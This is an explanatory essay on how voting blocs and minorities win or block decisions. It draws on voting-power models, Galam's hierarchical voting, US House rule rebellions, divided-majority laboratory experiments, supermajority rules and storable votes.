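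Gelman conjectures that no arrangement of blocs lasts. If the three blocs of three merge, for example, all nine voters are back at 27 percent, and any three can start again. Eguia, however, finds that the Court would settle into two blocs, one with three of the four liberals and the other with the three conservatives. They reach different conclusions because Eguia lets a single justice change blocs, or one bloc split, but doesn't let two rival blocs disband by agreement. His assumption seems closer to how opponents who distrust each other behave.

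Eguia warns that legal and ethical norms may keep real justices from making such pacts, and that he counts all cases as equally important. He also assumes that the same cases would have reached the Court, though they probably would not have if lawyers had known about the blocs.

Rivalry also changes how large a bloc should be. In Leech and Leech's legislature, a rival bloc of 20 raises the best size from 13 to 31, and a member is then decisive 14 percent of the time, down from 19 percent without the rival. When one bloc has 40 members and the other grows to a similar size, independents have more power than the members of either bloc.

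### Control through layers

A bloc can also form inside another bloc. Suppose a party holds 51 of the 100 seats in a legislature, decides its position by majority vote, and then votes as one. Within the party, a caucus of 26 does the same, and 14 members of the caucus always agree. Those 14 decide the caucus's position, the caucus decides the party's, and the party decides the legislature's. The 14 win even if the other 86 members disagree with them, because 37 of the 86 belong to the party and have promised to vote with it.

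That promise is the weak point of the arrangement, because the 25 party members outside the caucus have no influence over what the party does. If one of them leaves, the party has only 50 votes and can't pass a bill against united opposition. If two leave and vote with the other 49 members, they defeat the party by 51 to 49. The arrangement lasts only if those 25 value something else about the party, such as posts, nominations or keeping the other side out of power, or if they don't realise that the caucus votes as one.

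A far smaller group can control a vote when everyone else votes at random. Penrose described a chain in which 15 people control 99 percent of the decisions of 100 million voters. The 15 steer a group of 25, the 25 steer 69, the 69 steer 529, the 529 steer 30,000, and the 30,000 steer the whole electorate. Each bloc's size is about three times the square root of the size of the group it steers, so the other members' random votes outweigh it less than once in 700 decisions. Penrose's chain needs five layers, compared with about 23 for majorities inside majorities.

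But this works only if the members of every group between the 15 and the electorate vote as if by coin toss inside the group, then all follow its decision when they vote outside it. Even a 51 to 49 lean against the 30,000 among the 100 million voters would easily defeat them.

### Galam's hierarchy

The physicist Serge Galam studied layers of voting that nobody designed for control. In the model he describes in *Sociophysics* (Galam, 2008), each person supports either party A or party B. Random groups of people each elect a representative, the representatives form random groups that elect the next level, and so on up to a president. Everyone votes for their own party, and nobody changes sides as people do in his model of discussion groups.

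When groups of three are filled at random, the layers favour the larger party. If 43 percent of the population supports A, it has 40 percent of the representatives at the first level, 35 percent at the second, and practically none by the seventh. A minority could win if it chose where its supporters sat. Six levels of threes need 729 people at the bottom, and 64 of them could elect the president if they held two places in every group they needed to win.

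Groups of four can tie, and Galam gives ties to the party already in power. If B is in power, A wins a group only when it has three or four of the four members. If the share of A's supporters is p, the probability of this is

4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 4p³ − 3p⁴

A's share stays the same from one level to the next if p = 4p³ − 3p⁴. The only solution strictly between 0 and 1 is (1 + √13)/6, or about 77 percent. A's share grows at each level if it starts above that figure and shrinks if it starts below. Starting from 69 percent, it falls to 63, 53, 36, 14 and 1 percent, and then to almost nothing. The incumbents can therefore keep power with the support of less than a quarter of the population.

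Galam also reports simulations with 16,384 people and seven rounds of voting. A lost with 76.07 percent support and won with 77.05 percent, which he presents as a sharp threshold. These are single runs, though, and by his formula A had about an even chance of winning the presidency in the first case and an 85 percent chance in the second. With only a few levels, the outcome is uncertain over a much wider range of support, which Galam's approximation puts at 59 to 82 percent for three levels.

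Odd-sized groups can't tie, so the threshold is 50 percent. In even-sized groups, ties become rarer as the groups get larger and the threshold falls towards 50 percent, but *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (2013) shows that a challenger with 65 percent still loses in groups of six. Galam suggests giving the chair a casting vote to avoid the bias, but this helps only if the chair doesn't always favour the incumbents.

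A third party can do even better than an incumbent. Suppose A and B are hostile to each other, and supporters of both would rather have a small party, C, than their rival. Groups of three therefore elect C whenever they contain one supporter of each party. If A and B each have 45 percent support and C has 10, Galam's rule gives C 15 percent of the representatives at the first level, 22, 33, 47 and 66 percent at the next four, and an 85 percent chance of the presidency at the sixth.

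Galam's figures come from calculations and simulations, not from records of real organisations. They show how much the effect of a modest preference for the status quo can grow when it applies at each of several levels.

### When inner discipline fails: the US House

In the US House of Representatives, the leaders of the majority party control which bills reach the floor, mostly through "rules", procedural resolutions that set the terms of debate. By custom, members of the majority vote for their leaders' rule even when they intend to vote against the bill. In the Washington Examiner's *Mike Johnson's rule problem* (2025), Representative Don Bacon recalls the chairman of the Rules Committee telling new members in 2016, "Vote against the rule, and I'll kick your ass."

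While the custom holds, the party's leaders have great power over everyone else. A staff report by House Rules Committee Democrats (2025) counted 168 "closed" rules, which allow no amendments, under the Republican Speaker Mike Johnson, over 70 percent of all the rules issued in his time. The count comes from the opposing party. Closed rules also prevent Republicans who had no part in writing them from offering amendments. In 2022 the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, proposed that the party guarantee a vote on any amendment supported by a tenth of House Republicans.

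The journalist Carl Hulse writes that the custom had held for more than two decades until about a dozen Republicans broke it in 2023 to win concessions on policy. According to the Washington Examiner, four rules failed under Speaker Kevin McCarthy, and six more had failed under Johnson when its article was published.

In June 2026 Johnson lost another vote. Bullis (2026), in *Mike Johnson works to flip GOP holdouts*, counts 14 Republican rebels, about 3 percent of the House, who were angry that the Senate had not acted on a Republican elections bill. The defeat held up the annual defence policy bill and a spending bill, and Johnson sent the House home early, as Roll Call reported in *Recess to start early in House after GOP frustration boils over* (2026). The House adopted a new rule on July 14, and Roll Call's *Johnson appeases holdouts and unfreezes House floor* (2026) describes the rebels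 as satisfied for the moment. Ten days later Gorman (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Is 'Sick of This Shit' (But Sorry He Said So)* that members were threatening to block a bipartisan veterans' bill.

Eguia's theory doesn't predict this. It says that the threat to a party's unity comes from moderates, because a hard-line conservative gains nothing by helping the liberals win. But the members in his theory care only about the result of the vote at hand, whereas the House rebels were voting to stop business until their leaders gave them something else. They could do so because rule votes usually follow party lines. The Democrats supplied nearly all the votes against the rule, and the rebels had to add only a few.

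The Freedom Caucus has an internal rule much like the stricter one in Eguia's example. If 80 percent of the caucus votes to invoke it on a measure, all members must vote the same way. LegBranch's *Common myths about the House Freedom Caucus* calls it a myth that the group owes its power mainly to this rule. The 2026 blockade fits that view, since 14 votes were enough and the rebels shared a demand.

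A leader whose own members defect can let business stall, make concessions, or look for votes in the other party. McCarthy made spending deals with Democrats, and conservatives in his own party then removed him as Speaker. A leader can also punish the defectors, which Republicans considered after losing their majority in November 2026. The Main Street Caucus, a more moderate group, proposed letting the party strip committee seats and seniority from members who voted against rules. Johnson supported the plan, but some members of the Freedom Caucus threatened to leave the party's conference, its organisation in the House. According to *House GOP's push to rein in rule breakers falls flat* (Santaliz, 2026), the sponsor withdrew the proposal, saying that members needed to unite, and similar proposals from other Republicans failed the next day. The two groups agreed to meet regularly, which one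 conservative called a "gentleman's agreement", but the conservatives did not promise to stop voting against rules.

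## When the majority splits its votes

Under plurality rule, a majority can lose simply by backing too many candidates. Suppose a bloc has a share s of the votes and the rest divide equally among m rivals, so that each rival gets (1 − s)/m. The bloc comes first if its share is larger than that, which simplifies to

s > 1/(m + 1)

The bloc needs just over a third of the votes to beat two equal rivals, just over a quarter to beat three, and just over a sixth to beat five. A bloc with 17 percent therefore beats five rivals with 16.6 percent each, even if all the other voters detest it. These shares don't depend on the size of the electorate.

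Rivals are rarely equal, though, and the bloc has to beat the strongest of them. If that rival gets a fraction q of the votes that don't go to the bloc, the bloc needs more than q/(1 + q) of all the votes. When two rivals split the rest 60 to 40, this comes to 37.5 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for an even split. Minor candidates help the bloc only by taking votes from the leading rival.

The majority can beat a bloc with a share s of all votes only if one of its candidates gets more than s/(1 − s) of the majority's votes. That threshold is 56 percent if the bloc has 36 percent of all votes, two thirds if it has 40 percent, and 82 percent if it has 45 percent.

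### Two camps and a candidate neither wants

In 1770 the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda objected to the common belief that the candidate with the most votes must be the one the voters want. In his example, most voters prefer either of two candidates to a third, but they split their votes between those two and the third wins. Forsythe, Rietz and colleagues turned this into a laboratory game in *An Experimental Study of Voting Rules and Polls in Three-Candidate Elections* (1996), putting students into groups of 14 and paying each one according to who won.

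| Voters | Orange wins | Green wins | Blue wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Orange supporters | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.30 |
| 4 Green supporters | $1.20 | $1.60 | $0.30 |
| 6 Blue supporters | $0.60 | $0.60 | $1.90 |

Blue is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who would lose a two-way vote against every other candidate. Either of the others would beat Blue by eight votes to six. But if all 14 vote for their favourites, Blue wins with six votes while the others get four each.

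Under plurality rule, the game has three stable outcomes, in which no voter expects to gain by changing their own vote. In two of them, all eight majority voters choose the same option, either Orange or Green, and Blue loses. In the third, they split four to four and Blue wins with six votes. This split is stable because no single voter can change the result. If one Orange supporter switches to Green, Orange has three votes, Green five and Blue still six. Two would have to switch for Green to tie with Blue, and three for Green to win.

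An Orange supporter's best vote depends on which close race she thinks is more likely. If Orange and Blue are level, her vote for Orange is worth $1.30, the difference between $1.60 and $0.30. If Green and Blue are level, her vote for Green is worth $0.90. So she should switch to Green only if she thinks a close race between Green and Blue is at least 1.4 times as likely as one between Orange and Blue. If she expects everyone to vote for their favourite, she considers the two races equally likely and votes for Orange. The other seven reason the same way, so all eight vote for their favourites, as they expected.

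All eight would be better off uniting behind either Orange or Green, but the two camps disagree about which. Because the payoffs and camps are symmetrical, nothing in the game favours one over the other. The French political scientist Maurice Duverger thought that voters usually solve this problem, and "Duverger's law" is the claim that plurality rule favours two-party systems.

### Why uncertainty keeps the majority apart

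Explanations of Duverger's law usually assumed that everyone knows how popular each candidate is. In a large electorate, voters can then predict the result almost exactly and see which of the two challengers is closer to beating the disliked candidate. A vote for the other challenger is wasted, so that challenger should end up with no votes unless the two are tied. However, real third-place candidates often keep many votes.

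Myatt's *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (2007) explains this by dropping the assumption of common knowledge. Each voter in the model has to guess which challenger is ahead from private evidence, such as her own preference and what her acquaintances say. Her vote matters only if one of the challengers is on the verge of winning, so she compares how likely this is for each challenger.

Suppose the disliked candidate has 40 percent of the vote, so a challenger needs more than two thirds of the majority's votes to win. If everyone else in the majority votes for their favourite, Orange is close to winning only when about two thirds of the majority prefer Orange, and Green is close only when about one third do. Because these shares are so different, even weak evidence that Orange is more popular makes the first case much more likely than the second, which gives a Green supporter a strong reason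 to vote for Orange.

If the others also switch on weak evidence, either challenger can reach two thirds of the votes with a small lead in real popularity, such as 57 to 43. Those two situations are so close together that the same weak evidence barely distinguishes them, and the Green supporter has less reason to switch. Myatt calls this negative feedback, meaning that the more she expects others to switch, the less she should do so herself. This rules out a bandwagon. In the only equilibrium he finds, some voters switch and others don't, and a few switch to the less popular challenger because their acquaintances are unrepresentative.

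Myatt's formulas show when a minority can win. Suppose each majority voter knows the preferences of ten people, including herself, and typically values a win by her favourite about twice as much as a win by the other challenger. If the majority's preferences divide 60 to 40, such a voter correctly identifies the more popular challenger 79 percent of the time. The table gives the share of the majority that must prefer the more popular challenger for that challenger to beat the bloc.

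| Bloc's share of all votes | If everyone votes for their favourite | If voters switch as in Myatt's model |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 56% | 53% |
| 40% | 67% | 57% |
| 45% | 82% | 62% |

Switching helps the majority a great deal, but a bloc with 40 percent of the vote still wins whenever the majority splits more evenly than 57 to 43.

Public information can help a divided majority unite behind one challenger. When everyone sees the same opinion poll, each voter knows that the others have seen it too, which makes a bandwagon possible. If the poll is precise enough compared with private evidence, voters desert the trailing challenger completely. But such polls may be missing where they would help most. In the British general election of 1997, the unpopular Conservatives won between a third and a half of the three main parties' votes in 270 of England's 529 constituencies, yet pollsters conducted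 only 29 surveys of individual constituencies in the whole country.

A leader's speech, like a poll, can unite a divided majority. Dewan and Myatt (2006), in *Leading the Party*, model activists who all want the better of two policies but receive different evidence about which it is, and whose party fails if it splits. A leader's speech unites them if a ratio R is greater than 1. R increases with the unity that success requires and with the accuracy of a member's judgement, and it decreases the more the right policy depends on circumstances. If R is less than 1, a group of k leaders who pool their evidence and give a single message can still unite the party if k × R is greater than 1. If R is 0.3, for example, the group needs at least four leaders. The majority then unites by following a small group of its own members, but its policy responds less to what the other members have learned.

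### How laboratory majorities fared

Among strangers, the majority nearly always stays split. *Majority Requirements and Minority Representation* (Morton and Rietz, 2007) describes 48 plurality elections, which Forsythe, Rietz and two others also reported in 1993. Each group again had eight majority voters and six minority voters. There were no polls, and the students moved to new groups with new roles after every election. Blue, the Condorcet loser, won 38 elections and tied for first in eight more. Counting a tie as half a win, Blue won 88 percent of the time.

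In the 1996 experiment, groups stayed together for eight elections, and Blue's share of victories fell to 26 percent. Three of the six groups settled on one majority candidate in the first few elections and kept electing that candidate. In another group, two supporters of the trailing majority candidate refused to switch to the leading one. The leading candidate and Blue therefore got six votes each, and the last six elections all ended in ties.

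Blue's supporters could also split the majority again. In one group, Blue won the first two elections but lost the next two, and in the fifth several of Blue's supporters voted for the trailing majority candidate. This made that candidate look viable again, and some of the candidate's original supporters came back. The next two elections were ties between Blue and the leading majority candidate. A united minority with no chance of winning one election can therefore gain in later ones if some of its members vote for its weaker opponent.

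When voters had both a shared history and a poll before each election, Blue won 20 percent of the time. The polls helped the majority by putting one of its two candidates ahead of the other. This happened in 44 of the 48 polls, and the majority candidate who was ahead won or tied 41 of those elections. In the other four polls the two were level, and Blue won three of those elections and tied the fourth. Two groups used the polls to alternate between electing Orange and Green.

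Forsythe and colleagues ran only one session of 28 students for each arrangement, so the difference between 26 and 20 percent could easily be chance. The drop from 88 percent is much too large to dismiss, though it comes from comparing separate sessions. The students also knew exactly how many voters of each kind there were, so in Myatt's terms they had none of the uncertainty that real voters face. They still needed either practice or a poll to unite.

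### When the majority disagrees about facts

In *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (2013), Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer studied a majority whose members want the same thing but have different information. A computer secretly chose a red or a blue jar, and each of 12 voters saw one ball from it, which matched the jar's colour two times in three. Each voter earned 200 cents if the group elected the jar's colour, 110 cents if it elected the other colour, and 20 cents if a third option, gray, won. The computer cast either seven or nine votes for gray in every election.

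Voting for the colour one saw now has a benefit, because the group's votes show which jar is more likely, but it also divides the majority. If all 12 majority voters do this, gray wins 23 percent of the time when it has seven votes and 71 percent when it has nine.

The groups voted differently depending on the number of gray votes. Against seven, they voted for the colour of their ball 91 percent of the time throughout 100 elections. Against nine, all six groups eventually ignored their balls and united behind one colour, usually the first to have received more than six votes. They began to win reliably only after 21 to 83 elections.

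A larger minority can therefore do worse. A minority of nine could no longer win once the majority had united against it, while a minority of seven could still expect to win about one election in four or five. This agrees with Myatt's result that voters respond more strongly to their beliefs about who is ahead when they need more unity. By uniting, however, the majority stopped using its information and elected the wrong colour about half the time.

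Bouton and colleagues also ran the game under approval voting, in which each voter may vote for as many candidates as they like and the one with the most votes wins. A voter can then support both red and blue against gray. In the second half of the sessions, voters did so 24 percent of the time against seven gray votes and 52 percent against nine. In theory they should have done so 36 and 70 percent of the time, which would have cut gray's chance of winning to less than 1 percent and 1.5 percent respectively. Most of the variation was between people, as many always approved both colours and many others never did. Even so, the majority earned more than under plurality rule in every version of the game, and made fewer mistakes.

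### What other voting rules change

Forsythe and colleagues also tested approval voting and the Borda count, in which each voter gives two points to one candidate and one to another. Morton and Rietz tested a run-off, which holds a second vote between the top two candidates if nobody reaches half in the first. The table shows how often Blue, the Condorcet loser, won in these experiments, counting ties as fractions of a win.

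| Rule | Strangers, no polls | Same group for eight elections | Same group, with polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 88% | 26% | 20% |
| Run-off | 19% | – | – |
| Approval | – | 19% | 15% |
| Borda count | – | 10% | 11% |

The run-off makes the biggest difference, because majority voters don't have to agree on a candidate beforehand. They can support their favourite in the first round and unite in the second against whichever opponent remains. Blue won three run-offs and six first rounds. With only six supporters among 14 voters, Blue could reach half the votes in a first round only if majority voters abstained or voted for Blue.

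A Condorcet loser can't win a run-off in which everyone votes their preference, because it would lose a two-way vote against any other candidate. But a run-off protects the majority only if one of its candidates reaches the second round. If two minority candidates have 18 percent each and four majority candidates have 16 each, the run-off is between the two that most voters reject. A lower threshold for winning in the first round also weakens the protection. If it were 40 percent, Blue would win immediately with 43 percent. In Winter's laboratory experiment in *Essays in Theoretical Political Economy*, two-round elections with a flexible threshold produced both united and split majorities.

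A ranked ballot can achieve the same in one visit to the polls, if the count eliminates the weakest candidates in turn. If Orange and Green have four first choices each and Blue has six, either Orange or Green is eliminated, and the other gains its votes and beats Blue by eight to six. This can fail if voters leave their second choice blank. If three of the four who lost their favourite do so, Blue wins by six to five.

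The count can also eliminate a good compromise. Suppose 40 members of the hundred-person club now want to sell the clubhouse, 35 want to keep it as it is, and 25 want to renovate it, and both larger groups rank renovation second. Renovation would beat selling by 60 to 40 and keeping the clubhouse as it is by 65 to 35, but it is eliminated first because it has the fewest first-choice votes.

The Borda count uses each voter's whole ranking in a single count. If everyone in the laboratory game ranks the candidates honestly, and Blue's supporters divide their second choices equally, Orange and Green get 15 points each and Blue gets 12. Its weakness is that an Orange supporter can hurt Green by ranking Blue second, which gives Blue the point Green would have received. If one Orange supporter and one Green supporter each rank Blue second, all three candidates tie at 14 points. If three of the eight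 Orange and Green supporters do so, Blue wins.

Under approval voting, Green beats Blue with seven votes if three Orange supporters also approve Green. But each camp would rather the other made this concession, and if neither does, Blue wins, as under plurality rule. If everyone in both camps approves both candidates, Orange and Green tie. The political scientist Jack Nagel calls this the Burr dilemma, after the tie between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr in the US Electoral College in 1800. Bouton and colleagues reply that voters free of party discipline would not all do this, because a voter who expects such a tie can break it by approving only her favourite.

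The evidence that the voting rule matters is weaker than it looks from the table. In the groups that stayed together, Forsythe and colleagues found that the other two rules had only a marginally significant advantage over plurality. Granić (2016), in *The problem of the divided majority*, found that once voters had enough experience, the Condorcet loser won fairly few elections under plurality, approval and Borda alike, whether or not voters knew one another's preferences. A better rule probably helps most when voters have little practice with a particular set of candidates, as in a crowded party primary.

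### New York, 1970

In the 1970 election for a US Senate seat in New York, the Conservative James Buckley won with 38.8 percent of the three candidates' votes. Richard Ottinger, a Democrat, had 36.8 percent. Charles Goodell, a Republican also nominated by the small Liberal Party because he opposed the Vietnam War, had 24.3 percent. Political scientists often cite the result as an example of a majority that failed to coordinate.

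Myatt counts every vote for Ottinger or Goodell as a liberal vote. One of them needed 63.5 percent of the liberal votes to beat Buckley, and Ottinger got 60.2 percent. He lost by 116,958 votes, so he would have won if one Goodell voter in twelve had switched to him. Some people who preferred Goodell may already have voted for Ottinger, so Goodell could have had more support than his vote shows.

Buckley was a Condorcet loser if he would have lost a two-way race against each of his opponents. That depends on voters' second choices, which plurality ballots do not record. With the same voters, he would have needed 46 percent of Goodell's supporters to beat Ottinger and 30 percent of Ottinger's to beat Goodell.

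The 46 percent is harder to judge. Goodell was the Republican nominee, and some people presumably voted for him out of party loyalty rather than agreement about the war. Many of them might have preferred a Conservative to a Democrat. Buckley would probably have lost to Ottinger, given how many more votes he needed, but the vote totals don't prove it.

The same uncertainty applies to primaries. In the 1992 Democratic primary for a Senate seat in Illinois, Carol Moseley Braun won with 38 percent, against 35 for Alan Dixon and 27 for Albert Hofeld. She would have needed 44 percent of Hofeld's voters to beat Dixon alone, and because Illinois had no run-off, we don't know whether she would have won them. She went on to win the general election by 53 percent to 43, so winning a three-way primary with 38 percent does not necessarily mean that most of the wider electorate rejects the candidate.

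Moseley Braun was black, and if she had run in one of the southern states that require a majority, she would have faced Dixon again in a run-off. Mickey Michaux, another black candidate, came first in a North Carolina congressional primary in 1982 but lost the run-off. The lawyer Lani Guinier, who challenged such a rule in court in Arkansas, argued that it discouraged black voters from taking part. Morton and Rietz saw a similar effect in their laboratory, where race played no role. Blue's supporters, who could expect to win under plurality rule, lost nearly every election with a run-off and voted less and less as the session went on.

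## Minorities that can block, hold out or care more

A run-off keeps a minority from winning just because its opponents split their votes. But many constitutions require more than a simple majority for certain decisions, which lets a minority block them. With a quota of three quarters, for example, the 30 club members could block any proposal. If the quota is q, any group with more than 1 − q of the votes has a veto, and under unanimity a single person has one.

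Such a rule helps any group with enough votes to block. A three-quarters quota that stops 70 percent of a population from outlawing a religion also lets landlords with 26 percent of the votes defeat a housing law. A veto can only keep things as they are. Casella, Laslier and Macé (2016), in *Democracy for Polarized Committees*, point out that if the same 60 percent face the same 40 percent on every question, neither side can pass anything under a supermajority rule. This suits the 40 percent if they want nothing to change, but it doesn't help them if they want something new, such as their own school.

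A minority must also stay united to keep its veto. With a two-thirds quota, the 100-person club needs 67 votes to pass anything, so 34 members can block. A bloc of 34 loses its veto if one member defects, and a bloc of 40 loses it if seven do.

A higher quota doesn't always help small groups, either. *Minorities in Dictatorship and Democracy* (Samsonov, 2025) models a country with one large ethnic group and several small ones of equal size, which bargain over how to divide the government's resources. The quota represents the level of democracy. A quota below half stands for autocracy, because a few groups can then rule without the rest. Samsonov finds that the small groups do well when the quota is low, badly when it is in the middle, and well again when it is high.

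Suppose the large group has 60 percent of the population and four small groups have 10 percent each. At a quota of 30 percent, three small groups can rule together. At 51 percent, the large group can rule alone, and the four small groups can't rule even together. At 75 percent, the large group needs two small groups to rule. By the Shapley-Shubik index, each small group has 10 percent of the power at quotas of 30 and 75 percent, and none at 51 percent.

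Samsonov's examples include Syria under the Assads, a repressive regime that relied on Alawites and other small religious groups and tolerated Christians and Druze. He contrasts it with Sri Lanka, where elected governments in the 1970s and 1980s refused to recognise the language of the Tamils, about a quarter of the population. The cases fit the model, but he chose them to illustrate it, and a country's level of democracy is only a rough proxy for a quota.

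### Two seats in a hundred

A small party can have great power without a veto if neither of two larger parties can govern alone. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a 100-seat parliament where a government needs 51. Any two parties can form a government but none can do so alone, so the party with two seats has the same formal power as the others. Both of the main power indices give each party a third of the power.

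That position is fragile. If one seat moves from one large party to the other, the seats are 50, 48 and 2. The largest party can now govern with either of the others, and they can't govern without it. The Shapley-Shubik index gives it two thirds of the power and the other two a sixth each, so the party with 48 seats has no more power than the party with two. If another seat moves the same way, the largest party has a majority and the others have no power.

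Samsonov uses a bargaining game that David Baron and John Ferejohn introduced in 1989. In each round, a randomly chosen party proposes a division, with each party's odds proportional to its seats. If parties with enough votes accept, the game ends. Otherwise a new round begins. When the parties lose nothing by waiting, each of the three can expect a third of the total, in line with their equal formal power. The two-seat party proposes only 2 percent of the time, but a large party that proposes chooses it as a partner 98 percent of the time and gives it a third. If the two-seat party expected less than a third, it would accept a smaller share than a large party would, so both large parties would always choose it, and its expected share would rise.

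Actual coalition governments instead divide ministries roughly in proportion to the seats each party brings. The American sociologist William Gamson suggested in 1961 that coalition partners expect to share the rewards in proportion to the resources each contributes. In 1973 Eric Browne and Mark Franklin found that parties' shares of ministries in post-war European governments were close to their shares of coalition seats, though small parties tended to get slightly more. Paul Warwick and James Druckman later took into account that some ministries are more valuable than others and still found rough proportionality. Political scientists call this pattern Gamson's law. Under it, a party that brought two of a coalition's 51 seats would get about 4 percent of the ministries, which is less than one post in a cabinet of 20.

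This is strong evidence against treating a power index as a forecast of who gets which ministry. It is weaker evidence that small parties lack power, because a party can ask for things other than ministries. A party with two members of parliament has few people to put in a cabinet and may prefer a law, a subsidy or a promise not to do something. Its threat to switch sides may also not be credible. If its voters would never forgive it for joining one of the large parties, it has only one possible partner, and the power index overstates its strength. The large parties can also govern together, which becomes more attractive as the small party demands more.

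### When nobody wants deadlock

Blocking a decision can hurt the blockers too. *Group decision-making in the shadow of disagreement* (Eliaz, Ray and Razin, 2007) analyses groups whose members disagree about two options but would all prefer either one to no decision. One example is a university department that will lose a post if it can't agree on a candidate. Another is the jury that tried Lee Malvo, the younger of the two men accused of the Washington sniper shootings. Some jurors who had opposed conviction said afterwards that they thought it was better to reach a unanimous decision than to end with a hung jury.

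In the model, each member names option A, names option B, or says they are neutral, which counts as support for both. An option is eligible if its support reaches the quota. If only one option is eligible, the group adopts it. If both are, the group tosses a coin, and if neither is, the result is deadlock. With 1,000 members and a quota of 700, any 301 members who name one option can block the other. Members know how strongly they feel, but not how strongly the others feel or exactly how many are on each side.

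A member who prefers A can change the result only if exactly 300 others have named A, because she would then be the one who blocks B. What happens next depends on the other side:

- If B's supporters have not blocked A, naming A turns a coin toss into a certain win for A.
- If they have blocked A, naming A turns a win for B into deadlock.

Suppose A is worth 10 to her, B is worth 4, and deadlock is worth nothing. In the first case, she gains 3 by naming A, since a coin toss is worth 7 on average. In the second, she loses 4, since she gets deadlock instead of B. She should name A only if the first case is at least a third more likely than the second. If B were worth only 1 to her, she would gain 4.5 or lose 1, and she should name A even if the second case were four times as likely as the first. The members who care most therefore speak up, and the others go along.

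Deadlock is possible only because the quota is above a simple majority. If an odd number of people choose between two options by simple majority, the two sides can't block each other, so everyone can safely vote for their favourite and the larger side wins.

With a higher quota, the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. There is always an equilibrium in which the majority is more outspoken. Its members expect little opposition, so they readily name their favourite, and the minority mostly stays neutral to avoid deadlock. In another kind of equilibrium, everyone expects the minority to hold out, so most of the majority stay neutral unless they feel very strongly, which makes it safe for the minority to hold out. Eliaz and colleagues proved that this second kind exists in every large enough group if the minority's expected share is above the blocking share and the rule is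 not unanimity.

In one of their calculations, each of 1,000 members has a 40 percent chance of preferring A, and the quota is 700, so more than 300 declarations for one option block the other. In the minority's equilibrium, A's supporters name A if they value it at least 3.7 times as much as B, while B's supporters name B only if they value it at least about 160 times as much as A. On average, this gives roughly 340 declarations for A and 285 for B. Declarations for A nearly always exceed 300, while those for B do so only about one time in six. The group therefore adopts A about five times in six, although about 600 members prefer B, and most of the remaining cases end in deadlock.

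The figures depend on a very wide spread of feelings, in which nearly half of the members value their favourite at least 160 times as much as the alternative, but the minority's higher chance of winning does not. People will risk deadlock for a small gain only if the risk is small. In this equilibrium, minority members speak up for smaller gains than majority members do, so they must face a lower risk of being blocked. That is possible only if the majority makes fewer declarations than the minority, despite having more members.

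Group size matters because the minority has to be confident that it has enough members. In a group of four where each member has a 40 percent chance of preferring A, there is a 13 percent chance that nobody does. In an example of this size, Eliaz and colleagues found only an equilibrium in which the majority wins, but one in which the minority wins appeared when they raised the number to 12. In their other simulations, it typically appeared at around ten members, a common size for a committee.

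A minority that is too small to block has no such equilibrium in a large group, since its threat to hold out is empty. The minority's equilibrium can also disappear when the quota is close to unanimity, as it did when Eliaz and colleagues raised the quota in the group of 1,000 from 700 to 990. A higher quota makes it easier for each side to block the other, so holding out becomes riskier for the minority as well.

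They also considered two equally large sides and a chair who nearly always picks B when both options are eligible. B's supporters then have no reason to name B, because doing so would only risk deadlock. A's supporters can win only by blocking B, and they can do so safely because B's supporters are silent. The chair's bias toward B therefore helps A, which wins whenever it has enough supporters to block, and that happens more than half the time.

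The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a group will settle on, and it is much easier to prove that a minority could prevail than to show that minorities usually do. In an earlier draft of the paper, Eliaz, Ray and Razin (2003) contrast their result with the economist Colin Campbell's 1999 study of majority votes in which voting takes effort. In such votes, when both sides care equally, the minority fights harder but usually loses. The results differ because of the fear of deadlock, which a simple majority vote removes.

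The draft also considers members who prefer deadlock to the other option, and so name their favourite whatever the others do. Eliaz and colleagues believe their results would still hold with a few such members, but they did not prove it.

### A fixed budget of votes

A minority can also win on the issues it cares about most if its members can concentrate their votes on them. Under storable votes, a system that Casella proposed in 2005, no one has a veto. Each person gets the same fixed number of votes to divide among several issues, and a simple majority of the votes cast decides each issue.

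Suppose two people oppose three others on four issues, and each person has four votes. The minority has eight votes and the majority 12. If the majority puts three votes on each issue, the minority can put four on each of two issues and win both. But if the majority knows which two, it can put five votes on each of them and one on each of the others, and win all four. The minority therefore has to concentrate its votes and hide which issues it has chosen. Game theorists call this kind of problem the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields.

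A large enough majority doesn't need to guess where the minority will concentrate its votes. With four issues, five people can always defeat one by each casting one vote on every issue, because the one person has only four votes in total. Casella and colleagues show that with K issues, a minority can be sure of winning some of the time if it has at least 1/K as many members as the majority, concentrates its votes enough and picks its issues at random. That minimum is 1/(K + 1) of the whole committee, or 20 percent with four issues and 10 percent with nine.

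Casella and colleagues tested the system on 135 Columbia University students in 2015, using coloured balls for votes and four urns for the issues. Each committee had one minority member against two majority members, two against three, or two against four. The students chose alone in the first ten rounds and could exchange messages with their own side in the next ten. The minority would have lost every time with ordinary voting, but it won between 24 and 33 percent of the urns with storable votes, and did best when it was two against three.

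The students often departed from the strategies that theory recommends, but this made little difference. Almost all minority members put their balls in only one or two urns. Majority members were less consistent, some covering all four urns and others apparently trying to guess where the minority would go. Casella and colleagues calculated that the minority would still have won between 16 and 28 percent of the urns if the majority had known its habits and coordinated a perfect response. Letting members exchange messages hardly changed the results for either side.

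In larger committees, a majority can fail to use its advantage. Suppose four people face five over three issues, and each person has three votes to distribute. In one equilibrium, the minority wins two issues by putting six votes on each, while the majority puts all 15 of its votes on the third. No majority member can win either lost issue alone, because three votes don't beat six. Together, the majority could win all three issues, two by seven votes to six and the third by one to nothing. Casella and colleagues doubt that real voters would reach this equilibrium, because it would take a lot of coordination.

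All the issues in the experiment were worth the same, so it tested whether a minority can outwit a majority, not whether it wins on the issues it cares about most. In earlier studies of storable votes, the value of the issues varied, and participants cast more votes on the issues that mattered more to them. This is easier for voters because they don't need to guess what the others will do. But if everyone knows which issues the minority cares about, the majority knows where to expect its votes, and voters have to guess again.

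### Taleb's minority rule

Groups often settle matters without a vote, and a minority can then prevail because the others don't mind. The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb called this "the dominance of the stubborn minority" in his book *Skin in the Game* (2018). The Economist's *Black swan down* (2018), a mostly unfavourable review of the book, describes his example of people who keep kosher or halal. They never eat other food, but other people can eat theirs, so a caterer can make things simpler by serving halal meat to everyone. Evslin (2018) recalls in *The Most Intolerant Wins* that Catholics were a minority at his public school, but Friday lunch was always fish because they could not eat meat that day.

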